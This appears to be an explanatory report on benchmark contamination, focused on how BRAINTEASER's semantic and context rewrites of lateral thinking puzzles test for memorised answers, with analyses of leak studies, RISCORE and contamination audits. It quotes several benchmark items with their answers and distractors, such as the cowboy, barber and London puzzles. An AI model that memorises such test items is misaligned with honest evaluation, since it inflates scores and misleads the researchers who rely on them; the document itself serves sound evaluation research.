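# Semantic and context reconstruction of benchmark questions as a test for memorised answers

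## Memorised answers and why benchmark creators rewrite questions

Semantic reconstruction and context reconstruction are two ways of rewriting benchmark questions to test whether a language model answers them from memory. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, where the questions of public benchmarks also appear. A model that gives the right answer may have worked it out, or it may have seen the question in training. *BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) named the two kinds of rewriting and introduced a benchmark of lateral thinking puzzles, riddles that people solve only by giving up an assumption.

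### How test questions get into training data

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the usual ways benchmark questions enter training data. Web crawlers that collect training data may copy the benchmark's own files from a public repository, or collect blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that keep the structure of the questions. Developers later fine-tune the model on collections of instructions and answers, which may also contain benchmark-like questions. Some developers add test questions on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that a paraphrase of a question, the question's source document and a later discussion of the benchmark can all inflate scores, by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

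Benchmark information can leak through sources other than the benchmark's own files. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an example from a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports in open-source projects. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly the version of the software that introduced it, and this information was in the project's public release notes. OpenAI also probed three models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text word for word, for at least some tasks.

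Training text can contain test questions with or without their answers, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of the web corpus C4, treats the two cases separately. If the answers are included, the test set is no longer fit for measuring performance. Questions without answers can still mislead, though less directly. Anyone who has the training text can search it for test questions, but the count is rough. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, describes such a search for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The search missed copies whose formatting differed from the original and wrongly flagged some questions.

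The most direct recent evidence comes from the models' own output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not been fine-tuned, by giving each a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it continue writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often continued through the test set in order, reproducing questions, options and correct answers that were not in its input. A question counted as leaked only if its full text, options and reference answer all matched. By that standard, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and zero. One of the reproduced programming problems kept the original's misspelling "examble".

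The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recomputed the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh because it assumes that ERNIE would have failed every question it had memorised, when it might have solved some of them without having seen them before.

### Recall, reasoning and what a model stores

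Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand. An examiner cannot tell them apart by their scores, and usually cannot inspect a language model's training data.

In this report, contamination means that a model's training data includes benchmark questions or closely related ones, whether or not the model uses them to answer. Angulo and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for prior access that lets a system reach its score by some means other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Recall means answering from a stored question, answer or trick, while reasoning means working out the answer from what the question states.

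*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between memorization, comprehension and reasoning. It uses "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction of a sequence of words, which typically survives only small changes of wording. It defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. "Comprehension" falls between the two and means learned associations that hold up under paraphrase but involve no such search. Recall in the broader sense includes the paper's memorization and much of its comprehension.

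Answering from memory is sometimes legitimate. One of their examples is an MMLU question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never seen the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly work it out, so the question tests little besides stored knowledge. Recall becomes a problem when a benchmark's creators present a correct answer as evidence of reasoning.

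What a model stores can take three forms, and a rewritten question affects them differently:

- The exact wording of a question allows a model to complete the text from its opening words. It does not by itself supply the answer.
- The question with its answer is a link between a problem and its solution. The link may still work when the problem arrives in other words.
- The general trick is a way of solving a whole family of questions. A model that has learned it can answer a question of which it holds no copy.

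ERNIE's output, including the misspelling, is evidence that the model stored both wording and answers. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate the trick with a thought experiment about GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by something like "muscle memory", even though the problem is new. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate category from leaks of the question itself, in which they include paraphrased and translated copies.

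A model can also memorise an item without using it to perform better on a task. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorisation and exploitation separately on BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words. They mixed labelled examples from a classification task into Wikipedia text, trained the model on the mixture, and held back a comparable set of test examples. They measured memorisation as how much better the model filled in the masked labels of seen examples than of held-back ones, and exploitation as the same gap on the classification task after fine-tuning. When each example appeared 200 times in the training text, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in a much larger body of Wikipedia text, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was under 1.

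When Magar and Schwartz put the examples early in training, exploitation rose as high as 17 points and exceeded measured memorisation, which suggests that the masked-label test misses some of what a model has stored. Their models were small even for 2022, and they warn that some results may not carry over to larger ones. But the distinction between memorisation and exploitation doesn't depend on the particular numbers, and it limits what the leak counts above can show. Reciting a question shows that a model has stored it, but not that the stored copy produced the correct answer.

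*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) examined that further question with newer models, using 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with four candidate values. A private list determined the right value, so a model could not find it by reasoning. Singh trained two versions of each model per domain, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the two versions on the same task. Training on the answers raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, from a base close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average gain was practically the same on paraphrased tasks, at 6.3 points. It fell to about 4 points when Singh changed the structure of the tasks, for example by renaming tables or functions, but only two of the four combinations of model and domain accounted for the fall. Singh applied the added training at reduced strength, so the size of these gains is no guide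 to contamination in released models. The gain on paraphrased tasks is more informative, because it shows that a model can still use a memorised answer after the question has been reworded.

### Lateral thinking puzzles

*Augmenting Lateral Thinking in Language Models with Humor and Riddle Data* (2024) quotes a multiple-choice puzzle from the BRAINTEASER task about how a man can shave every day yet keep his beard long. The correct answer is that he is a barber, and the people he shaves are his customers. The wrong options, which test designers call distractors, include "He wants to maintain his appearance".

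The puzzle seems contradictory only because the reader assumes, without noticing, that a man who shaves is shaving himself. Jiang and colleagues describe lateral thinking puzzles in these terms. A puzzle combines explicit statements with others that readers infer by common sense, and the whole set looks impossible because one of the inferred statements, the misleading assumption, is wrong. They contrast these puzzles with tasks that call for "vertical" thinking, where common sense helps rather than misleads, such as working out that one floods a room by filling it with water.

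Psychologists call riddles of this kind stumpers. Maya Bar-Hillel, who collected them in *Stumpers* (2021), defines a stumper as a riddle whose solution is so elusive that it typically does not come to mind, at least at first. The story brings to mind a mental representation, usually a visual one, that does not include the solution, and most people fail to replace it. In the barber riddle, people presumably picture a man at his own bathroom mirror. Jiang and colleagues borrow the term from earlier work by Bar-Hillel and colleagues, but use it to mean the misleading assumption that blocks the solution.

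These puzzles are unusually easy to answer from memory, though they look like a good test of flexible thinking. People share riddles for the sake of the solution, so the two tend to appear together. *Riddle of the Day 4/2*, a post on a George Washington University blog, gives a version of the shaving riddle, and its first two comments are "A barber" and "A barber!" A web crawler that copies the page gets the question and its answer within a few lines of each other. Jiang and colleagues took their puzzles from public riddle websites and acknowledged that the same pages might be in the models' training data. Knowing the answer to a stumper also removes all of its difficulty, whereas someone who remembers the method for a long calculation still has to carry it out.

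Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested directly for memorised wording by giving nine models the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles from the internet and asking for the rest word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, and those that reproduced more also answered more of the riddles correctly (a rank correlation of 0.88). The correlation alone doesn't show that memorisation led to the correct answers, since a stronger model might be better both at remembering text and at solving riddles. In the same study, 100 people answered riddles from the set, and the researchers left out the eight responses affected by prior familiarity. Familiarity is harder to identify in models, because a developer may not know what the training data contained and a model's own answers about what it has seen are not very reliable.

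### The two rewrites and the original prediction

Jiang and colleagues could not remove the puzzles from the models' training data, so they changed the puzzles. A semantic variant rewords the puzzle but keeps the answer and the distractors. A context variant keeps the misleading assumption but moves it to a new setting, with a new answer. For example, a semantic variant of the barber puzzle might describe a man who uses a razor daily but whose beard stays as long as ever. The answer is still that he is a barber. A context variant might describe a woman who cuts hair every day although her own reaches her waist. The answer is that she is a hairdresser, and the reader again has to drop the assumption that the person is cutting their own hair.

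They predicted that a model that has learned to reason would solve both variants "easily", whereas one that has memorised the answer "would stumble". Three of them, Jiang, Ilievski and Ma (2024), explained why in *SemEval-2024 Task 9*, when they turned the benchmark into a public competition. The original and its variants require the same reasoning, they argued, so a strong reasoner should consistently get all of them right.

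The prediction fits a model that has stored only the exact wording. It fits less well when the model has stored a link between question and answer, which survived paraphrasing almost intact in Singh's experiment. A model that has learned the trick behind a puzzle might also pass every version. Jiang, Ilievski and Ma recognised part of this problem, as they expected most of the competition's lateral patterns to appear in both the training and test puzzles, which would give an advantage to systems fine-tuned on the training set. It is therefore unclear how much a model's failure or success on the rewritten puzzles reveals about where its original answers came from.

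## How semantic and context variants are made

How much of the original puzzle survives rewriting affects what the new version can reveal about memory. Jiang and colleagues built BRAINTEASER in three stages, each of which affects what a model could recall. They collected puzzles, turned them into multiple-choice questions, and then wrote two variants of each.

### From web riddles to multiple-choice questions

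The researchers crawled more than ten thousand puzzles, with their answers, from public websites such as riddles.com. They removed near-duplicates with software that measures how similar two sentences are, and corrected typos with a spelling tool followed by a human check. They then reviewed the rest by hand and kept the 373 that fit their definition of lateral thinking, fewer than one in 25 of the puzzles they had crawled.

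Of these, 209 are sentence puzzles, like the one about the barber, in which the misleading assumption concerns the situation. The other 164 are word puzzles, in which the solver has to stop thinking about what a word means and look at its letters. In one, the solver must name a cheese that is made backwards. The answer is Edam, "made" spelled backwards.

On the websites, the puzzles are open questions. Jiang and colleagues made them multiple-choice because a puzzle can have several good explanations and free answers are hard to score. They also tried the open format on 30 context variants, with three experts marking the answers out of 5. People averaged 2.64 and ChatGPT 2.62, and people gave up 18% of the time. Multiple choice avoids these problems but makes recall easier, since a model only has to recognise the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that the format lets a model be right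 for the wrong reasons. However, they wrote the distractors themselves, so a model's training data might include a riddle and its answer from the web but not the set of options.

To write distractors for a sentence puzzle, they first listed its premises, both stated and inferred. Their main example asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay for two days and leave on Wednesday. It has five premises:

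1. The cowboy arrives on a Friday.
2. He spends two days in town.
3. He leaves on Wednesday.
4. Wednesday is a day, the third of the week.
5. Two days after a Friday comes a Sunday.

The puzzle states the first three premises, and the reader assumes the other two. Jiang and colleagues define a solution as an explanation that contradicts no premise. No such explanation exists while the fourth premise remains. The correct answer, "His horse is named Wednesday", removes that premise. The cowboy then arrives on Friday, stays until Sunday, and rides out on a horse called Wednesday.

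A distractor overturns one of the other premises and leaves the misleading assumption in place. In the cowboy puzzle, one distractor changes the second premise (he stays in bed for two days while in town) and another changes the fifth (Friday and Saturday are holidays). The researchers generated candidate distractors with COMET, a language model that produces commonsense inferences, such as what might follow an event or hinder it. They then selected and edited the candidates by hand.

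Jiang and colleagues' claim that this procedure guarantees that the distractors are wrong seems too strong, because when premises conflict, dropping any one of several may remove the conflict. If the two days are only the time the cowboy spent in bed, he could have been in town for five days and left on an ordinary Wednesday. The horse is the better-known answer, but a careful solver could defend the answer about the bed. On a question like this, a model that recalls the riddle has an advantage over one that works through the options.

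Word puzzles needed another method, because their distractors have to resemble the answer in meaning. These distractors came from WordNet, a database of related words, and from Wikipedia categories. If the answer is Edam, the distractors could be mozzarella and cheddar.

Every question also has the option "None of the above", which is meant to represent a person who can't abandon the assumption and gives up. In 6% of the questions, the researchers replaced the correct answer with another distractor, so that "None of the above" became correct. A memorised answer doesn't help with these questions because it isn't among the options.

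### The three forms of a puzzle

For the semantic variants, Jiang and colleagues ran each question through the rephrasing tool QuillBot. Human annotators then refined the wording and checked that every premise was unchanged. For the context variants, they prompted GPT-4 to draft a version in a new setting, and annotators corrected the drafts by hand. They produced new distractors by the same method as before. With three forms of each of the 373 puzzles, the benchmark has 1,119 questions, of which 627 are sentence puzzles and 492 are word puzzles.

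The cowboy puzzle looks like this in its three forms, leaving out "None of the above", which appears in all of them:

| Form | Situation | Correct answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A cowboy rides in on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday | The horse is called Wednesday | He spends two days in bed; Friday and Saturday are holidays |
| Semantic variant | The same cowboy "comes" into town and later "rides away" | Same as the original | Same as the original |
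| Context variant | A pilot leaves Los Angeles on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands in Tokyo on Tuesday | The plane is called Tuesday | He flies fast after the first 24 hours; there was a week-long holiday |

One of the word puzzles is "What part of London is in France?" The answer is the letter N, and the distractors are the letters O and L. In the semantic variant, the question becomes which area of London is inside France, and the options stay the same. In the context variant, the question becomes what part of Korea is in China, and the answer is the letter A.

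Context variants can also differ much more from the original. The task page from SemEval, the competition series that hosted BRAINTEASER in 2024, gives the barber puzzle in all three forms. In the semantic variant, a man "preserves a lengthy beard despite shaving every day". In the context variant, Tom attends class every day but does no homework, and the answer is that he is a teacher. The reader has to drop the assumption that someone who attends class is a student. The two variants share hardly any wording apart from "every day".

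An appendix to the BRAINTEASER paper gives another context variant of the same puzzle, in which a man goes to his football team every day but never plays, because he is the coach. Jiang and colleagues consider it easier than the barber version, since "coach" is a likely answer even for someone who starts from the ordinary assumption. The difficulty of a context variant therefore depends partly on the new setting the writer chooses.

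Jiang (2024) announced the release of the full dataset in *Competition data avaiable*. The dataset came in a password-protected file meant to keep out automatic crawlers. Han and Dai (2025) released a separate collection with a similar name in *The Brainteaser dataset*.

### How well the variants match their originals

Three expert annotators checked a random sample of 102 examples, about 9% of the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues asked them whether the original puzzle and its answer made sense, and whether the variants still required the same reasoning. On average, the annotators rated 99% of the originals as valid. They judged 100% of the semantic variants and 97% of the context variants to be consistent with their originals. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

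This is good evidence that the variants keep the intended line of reasoning. It doesn't show that they are equally hard, because the annotators did not rate difficulty, and the football coach example suggests that some are easier. The annotators also knew what they were supposed to find, since their instructions explained the three forms and they were asked to confirm that each variant had the right relation to its original. They were not asked how much wording a variant shared with the original, or whether someone who knew the old answer could guess the new one, which matters most for a test of recall.

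### What each rewrite leaves intact

A semantic variant changes very little. The rephrased cowboy puzzle still has a cowboy, a town, a Friday, two days and a Wednesday, and its answer options are the same word for word. A model that has stored the phrase "His horse is named Wednesday" could therefore pick it out of the list even if it failed to match the reworded question to anything in its training data.

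The context variant of the cowboy puzzle has new options, but they follow the old pattern. In both puzzles, the correct answer is that the man's means of transport is named after a weekday. One distractor in each is about how he spent his time, and the other is about a holiday. A model that has memorised the cowboy puzzle's answer could solve the pilot's puzzle by choosing the option in which something is named after a weekday, without detecting that the dates conflict.

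At least one context variant has the same answer as its original, although by the researchers' definition it should have a new one. In the original puzzle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet, and in the variant, a man must cross a river without swimming or using a bridge. The answer to both is that the river was frozen.

Word puzzles leave even less room for change than sentence puzzles, because their questions average about 11 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 35. In the London puzzle, the context variant is closer to the original wording than the semantic variant, because it replaces two of the seven words (the place names) while the semantic variant replaces three. The context variant's answer is a different letter, but a model that has learned to look for a letter both names share can find it the same way.

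Sadeghi, Abaskohi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tried to prevent this kind of light substitution in *uTeBC-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, a competition entry that used a language model to generate both kinds of variant. For context variants, they instructed the model not to simply replace some of the entities in the puzzle. Yet one of the two examples in their prompt comes close to doing that. In the original puzzle, the solver must explain how two fathers and two boys can share three apples and get one each. In the variant, two mothers and two daughters receive only three forms. The standard solution to the original is that the group is a grandfather, a father and a son, and making them a grandmother, a mother and a daughter solves the variant.

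In their other example, a woman shoots her husband, holds him underwater, hangs him, and then goes out to dinner with him. The usual answer is that she photographed him and developed the print. In the variant, a woman shoots at people in a crowded park without killing anyone. The story is quite different, but it relies on the same double meaning of "shoot", so someone who knows the first riddle needs little thought to solve the second.

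Sadeghi and colleagues also give a rough measure of how much the variants differ from the originals. They used each of the 507 sentence questions in the competition's training set as a search query, retrieved the five questions closest to it in meaning, and counted how many of its three forms (original, semantic variant and context variant) were among them. The basic search found 75% of the forms. It would have scored 33% by finding only the query itself, which counted as one of the three. They report that originals and semantic variants seemed closely related, while the search sometimes failed to connect the context variant to the other two. This suggests that context variants are generally further from their originals than semantic variants are, though many are still close enough for a basic search to find.

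A writer can change more than the setting. For example, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) turns a puzzle about chameleons that change colour into one about football fans who switch teams, and also changes the numbers. Among BRAINTEASER's context variants, the schoolteacher puzzle has almost nothing in common with the barber puzzle on the surface, while the London puzzle has just two names replaced. A single accuracy figure for these variants averages over very different amounts of change.

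### Context variants as worked examples: RISCORE

*RISCORE* (Panagiotopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence of how much seeing an original with its answer helps a model solve the context variant. It used context variants to teach models rather than to test them, through few-shot prompting, in which a model receives a few solved examples before the question it has to answer. People usually choose examples that resemble the question. This can go wrong for riddles, because two riddles may share only their vocabulary. "What has a beard but never needs to shave?" sounds like the barber puzzle, but the answer is a tree. The puzzle about Tom, who attends class but does no homework, sounds nothing like the barber puzzle but relies on the same trick.

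RISCORE therefore pairs each example with a context variant of itself. To produce the variants without human help, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues automated the BRAINTEASER procedure in three steps:

1. **A new question and answer.** A language model, usually the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, receives the original puzzle with its correct answer and moves both to a new scenario, with instructions to keep the misleading assumption. In some runs, the prompt also includes hand-made pairs from BRAINTEASER as a guide.
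2. **New distractors.** A model adapts the original's distractors to the new scenario, one at a time and without seeing the new answer. It also suggests one further wrong answer that a person might plausibly give. The program picks two of these at random and adds "None of the above".
3. **Assembly.** The program puts the correct answer in a random position among the options, so that its place gives nothing away.

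The researchers filtered the new questions, but for BRAINTEASER the filter only rejects questions shorter than seven words, about 2% of the total. The procedure doesn't check that the new puzzle depends on the same assumption. They found that the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote poor lateral thinking puzzles, and they used it only for distractors.

The RISCORE paper tested five models on 40 sentence puzzles in all three forms, 120 questions in total, and drew the examples from the other 169 puzzles. The baselines were step-by-step prompting without examples, randomly chosen examples, randomly chosen examples with written explanations, and examples chosen for their similarity to the question. Prompts with examples had two, four or eight. RISCORE's variants counted towards these totals, so a prompt with four examples contained two puzzles and one variant of each.

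The table shows accuracy in per cent for similar examples, with BRAINTEASER's hand-made variants:

| Model | 2 puzzles | Same 2 with variants | 4 puzzles | Same 4 with variants | 8 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 82.5 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.0 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7 | 56.7 | 45.8 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
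| Qwen2 7B | 60.0 | 64.2 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 68.0 |

With four examples, all five models scored higher when given two puzzles and their variants than when given four separate puzzles, by about four points on average. With eight examples, four of the five scored higher with four puzzles and their variants than with eight separate puzzles, by about two points. The paper claims that the pairs did better in every one of these comparisons, but Llama 3 8B scored slightly lower with the four pairs. With two examples, three of the five models scored lower with one puzzle and its variant than with two separate puzzles.

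A more direct comparison in the table is between the same puzzles with and without their variants. Adding the variants raised accuracy in all ten cases, by roughly three to four points on average. This is some evidence that seeing a trick in a second setting helps a model use it elsewhere.

The effect is small, however. Each question is worth 0.8 points, so a gain of four points is about five of the 120 questions, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness. The effect also depends on choosing similar examples. When Panagiotopoulos and colleagues chose examples at random, prompts with hand-made variants scored higher in only five of the ten comparisons with four or eight examples, and their average accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary random examples.

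The similarity baseline may also have been weaker than it looks. The researchers searched the whole training set, which contains all three forms of each puzzle. Sadeghi and colleagues found that such a search tends to place an original next to its semantic variant, so some of the "four similar puzzles" may have been different forms of the same puzzle.

Results for the automated variants were much less favourable. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues tried three combinations of models for writing the variants, which gives 45 comparisons with the same number of similar examples. The automated variants won 13 of these and tied three, which doesn't support the paper's description of the improvements as consistent. The tally was the same on RiddleSense, a larger collection of riddles that depend on common sense and figurative language, where most of the wins came with eight examples. Human correction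 seems to matter a good deal, which is a reason for caution about any benchmark whose context variants come straight from a model.

RISCORE measured whether a solved pair helps with some other puzzle, so these results don't directly measure how much an original helps with its own variant. The test puzzles and the examples came from separate groups, so no prompt contained a relative of the puzzle being tested. The competition's organisers, Jiang and colleagues, did expect the same lateral patterns to recur across the two sets. An original has more in common with its own variant than with most other puzzles, so one would expect it to help at least as much there. If so, part of a model's accuracy on context variants could come from having seen the originals, even when the model has no stored answer to the new question.

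A similar experiment in the BRAINTEASER paper had a less encouraging result. Jiang and colleagues wrote new context variants of eight puzzles, four of each type, and gave ChatGPT and another model up to eight of them as examples. They saw no clear effect on sentence puzzles and a slight benefit on word puzzles, and concluded that models can hardly learn general patterns from such examples. But the experiment could show little about closely related puzzles, because four sentence puzzles account for only 12 of the 627 sentence questions, and even a perfect score on those would barely have raised the average.

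### Riddles in seven Indian languages

*The Riddle of Reflection* (Abhinav P M, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, using context variants of traditional riddles in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. One of the Hindi riddles describes a place with roads but no cars, forests but no trees, and cities but no houses. The answer is a map. A context variant describes something with people but no life, space but no measurement, and time but no movement. The answer is a photograph.

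Their selection of variants took more effort than RISCORE's. Native speakers first compared seven models' rewrites of ten riddles per language, without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models then wrote 40 to 50 candidates for each of 96 riddles per language, and native speakers kept the best four.

The Indian-language annotators agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.55 to 0.61, depending on the language. BRAINTEASER's annotators reached 0.948, but they only had to confirm that a finished variant used the same reasoning. The Indian-language annotators also had to judge how original, clear and culturally fitting each candidate was, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

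Abhinav P M and colleagues then tested five models on the original riddles, in some cases after giving them two or four solved context variants of the same riddle. Across all models and languages, the variants hardly raised average accuracy, which was 21.5% with no examples, 22.4% with four context variants, and 23.2% with four riddles chosen at random. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, fell from 41.5% with no examples to 38.4% with four variants.

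This counts against the idea that a solved, related riddle gives away the answer, though it may not carry over to BRAINTEASER. The Indian-language riddles had no answer options, so a model that had picked up the pattern from the photograph example still had to produce the answer "map", and the researchers counted only answers that matched the reference. BRAINTEASER lists the answer among the options, so a model that has picked up the pattern only has to select the one that fits. The Indian-language examples were also in the prompt rather than in the training data, where a popular riddle may have appeared hundreds of times.

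## What a difference in scores can and cannot show

Jiang and colleagues expected a reasoning model to pass both variants and a memorising model to fail them. Whether they are right depends on what the model has memorised and on how hard the variants would be for a model that had memorised nothing.

### Four idealised solvers

Imagine four solvers, each with only one way of answering:

- The wording solver has stored a riddle page as a string of words, with the answer after the question. It gives the answer only when the question arrives in exactly those words.
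- The answer solver has stored a link between a puzzle and its solution. It knows that the cowboy's horse is called Wednesday, however the question is phrased.
- The trick solver has no stored copy of the puzzle, but it has learned that when the days in a riddle don't add up, one of them is probably a name.
- The reasoner has stored nothing useful. It notices that the premises conflict, tries dropping them one at a time, and keeps the explanation that removes the conflict.

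When a solver's method fails, it guesses among the four options and is right 25% of the time. If all three forms are equally hard and the reasoner never slips, the expected accuracies in per cent are:

| Solver | Original | Semantic variant | Context variant | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording solver | 100 | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| Answer solver | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Trick solver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
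| Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The semantic variant exposes only the wording solver, while the context variant also exposes the answer solver. Neither variant distinguishes the trick solver from the reasoner, however many puzzles the benchmark has.

BRAINTEASER's answer options weaken the test further because they can let a solver pass a variant by recall instead of reasoning. A solver that relies on memorised wording may recognise the old answer among a semantic variant's options, and one that relies on a memorised answer may pass a context variant by choosing the option most like it.

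A real model probably mixes these methods. If it answers a fifth of the puzzles from stored answers and works out the rest, its accuracy falls from 100% on the originals to 85% on the context variants. The 15-point form gap doesn't show which puzzles it had memorised.

Group accuracy, the share of puzzles for which a model gets all three forms right, follows each puzzle separately, but ordinary mistakes also lower it. A model that has seen none of the puzzles and has an independent 80% chance of answering each form correctly gets all three right only 51% of the time. Low group accuracy is therefore evidence of inconsistency, which can have causes other than memory.

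### Two sources of a form gap

The table assumes that the three forms are equally hard. In practice, rewriting a question can change its difficulty, which creates a form gap even in a model with no memory of the original. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, a method for auditing benchmark scores, express the form gap as a sum:

**form gap = advantage from exposure + gap from rewriting alone**

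The second term is the gap that the same model would show if it had never encountered the questions. Evaluators can measure the total, but they can't observe this term directly because they don't have a copy of the model trained without the questions. Opoku and Banahene apply the equation to rewordings that keep the answer, but the same reasoning works for context variants.

If some of the benefit of having seen a question carries over to its variant, the advantage from exposure is smaller than the full benefit. Suppose exposure raises accuracy by 20 points on the originals and by 15 on their variants. The form gap then includes only the 5-point difference. For an answer solver facing semantic variants, the difference is zero. It was also close to zero in one of Opoku and Banahene's experiments, where training on the originals raised a model's accuracy by 18 points on those questions and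 by slightly more on rewordings it had never seen.

The gap from rewriting can be positive or negative. It is negative if the variants are easier than the originals, as Jiang and colleagues suspect their context variants are. The originals are meant to mislead people and often use rare words and unusual sentence structures, while the misleading association may be weaker in the new setting. Selection probably contributes too, since people pass on the riddles that fool them, and new variants haven't been selected this way.

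Rewriting can also make a question harder, for instance by making it clumsy or ambiguous. A reanalysis that Opoku and Banahene cite found that paraphrasing alone lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text.

Two invented models show how misleading the total can be. Each answers 100 originals and 100 variants:

| | Model A | Model B |
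|---|---|---|
| Originals it could solve without exposure | 60 | 70 |
| Originals it solves | 75 | 70 |
| Variants it solves | 75 | 58 |
| Form gap | 0 | 12 |
| Advantage from exposure | 15 | 0 |
| Gap from rewriting alone | −15 | 12 |

Model A has memorised the answers to 15 puzzles that it couldn't otherwise solve. Those answers don't help with the variants, but the variants are easier, and it solves 75 of them. The two effects cancel out, so Model A shows no form gap. Model B wasn't trained on any of the puzzles, but it loses 12 points because the variants are harder. Anyone who took the form gap as a measure of memorisation would wrongly conclude that Model B had memorised answers and Model A hadn't.

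A difference in difficulty can easily be mistaken for contamination. *ConStat* (2024), which presents a statistical test for contamination, describes making the original questions slightly easier than the comparison set. A simple comparison of average scores then indicated contamination where there was none.

### Separating the two terms

One way to estimate the gap caused by rewriting is to give both forms to a model that has not seen the questions, since any gap it shows must come from the rewriting. But this gap depends on the model as well as the questions. A weak model that guesses on both forms shows no gap, and a model that gets nearly everything right can show only a small one. *ConStat* therefore compares the suspect model with several reference models and allows for a nonlinear relationship between scores on the two sets.

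Suitable reference models may not exist for old riddles, because any model that can solve them has probably been trained on much of the public web.

The other approach is to write new questions, keep them private, and rewrite them in the same way as the benchmark questions. No model can have memorised these questions, so any gap in scores between the original and rewritten versions comes from the rewriting. Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 mathematics problems and 40 science questions for this purpose, each with two rewrites.

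They then had to assume that rewriting alone would cause a similar gap on the benchmark and on the private questions, and they made this explicit by setting a maximum difference between the two. Suppose the form gap is 12 points on the benchmark and 9 on the private questions, and the evaluator allows a difference of up to 2 points. The advantage from exposure is then between 1 and 5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

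Sampling error can hide a serious problem. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits with 200 benchmark questions and their private sets, and added a ten-point advantage on the originals. Their rule for claiming exposure detected it in only 5% of the mathematics audits and 11% of the science audits. BRAINTEASER has about 200 original sentence puzzles and fewer word puzzles, so a similar audit would also be unlikely to detect an advantage of that size.

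The difference between a model's scores on original and rewritten questions can depend on how the evaluator collects the answers. On the 40 private science questions, one small model scored 8.8 points lower on the originals than on the rewrites when the researchers used the probability it gave each option. When they asked it to write the letter of its answer, it scored 8.8 points higher on the originals.

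Human judgement can't replace these measurements. BRAINTEASER's annotators confirmed that the variants required the same reasoning as the originals, but Opoku and Banahene point out that even direct human ratings of difficulty can't put a limit on the difference in a particular model's accuracy.

Private questions would also be harder to create for lateral thinking puzzles than for school mathematics. A researcher can write a new word problem much like the old ones, but a newly invented riddle may be easier than one that has survived years of retelling. If so, rewriting the new riddle would affect its difficulty differently from rewriting an old one.

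### Knowing a solution without using it

Even if the forms were equally hard, failing a context variant wouldn't prove that a model had only recalled the original. People often know a solution and could adapt it, but don't think to use it.

Gick and Holyoak (1980) provided the classic evidence in *Analogical Problem Solving*, where they gave students a medical puzzle called the radiation problem. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

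Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so the general sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. The story resembles the radiation problem much as an original puzzle resembles its context variant, in that the setting and the answer change but the idea behind the solution is the same.

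When the researchers told students that the story might help, most made the connection. In the first experiment, all ten students who had read the story found the solution, compared with none of the ten who had not. In a larger experiment, with written booklets and no help from an experimenter, 76% of those who had read the story found it, compared with 8% of those who had not. A third group read a version in which the general splits up the army to stage a parade, so that the solution looked the same but the problem was different, and 49% of them solved the radiation problem.

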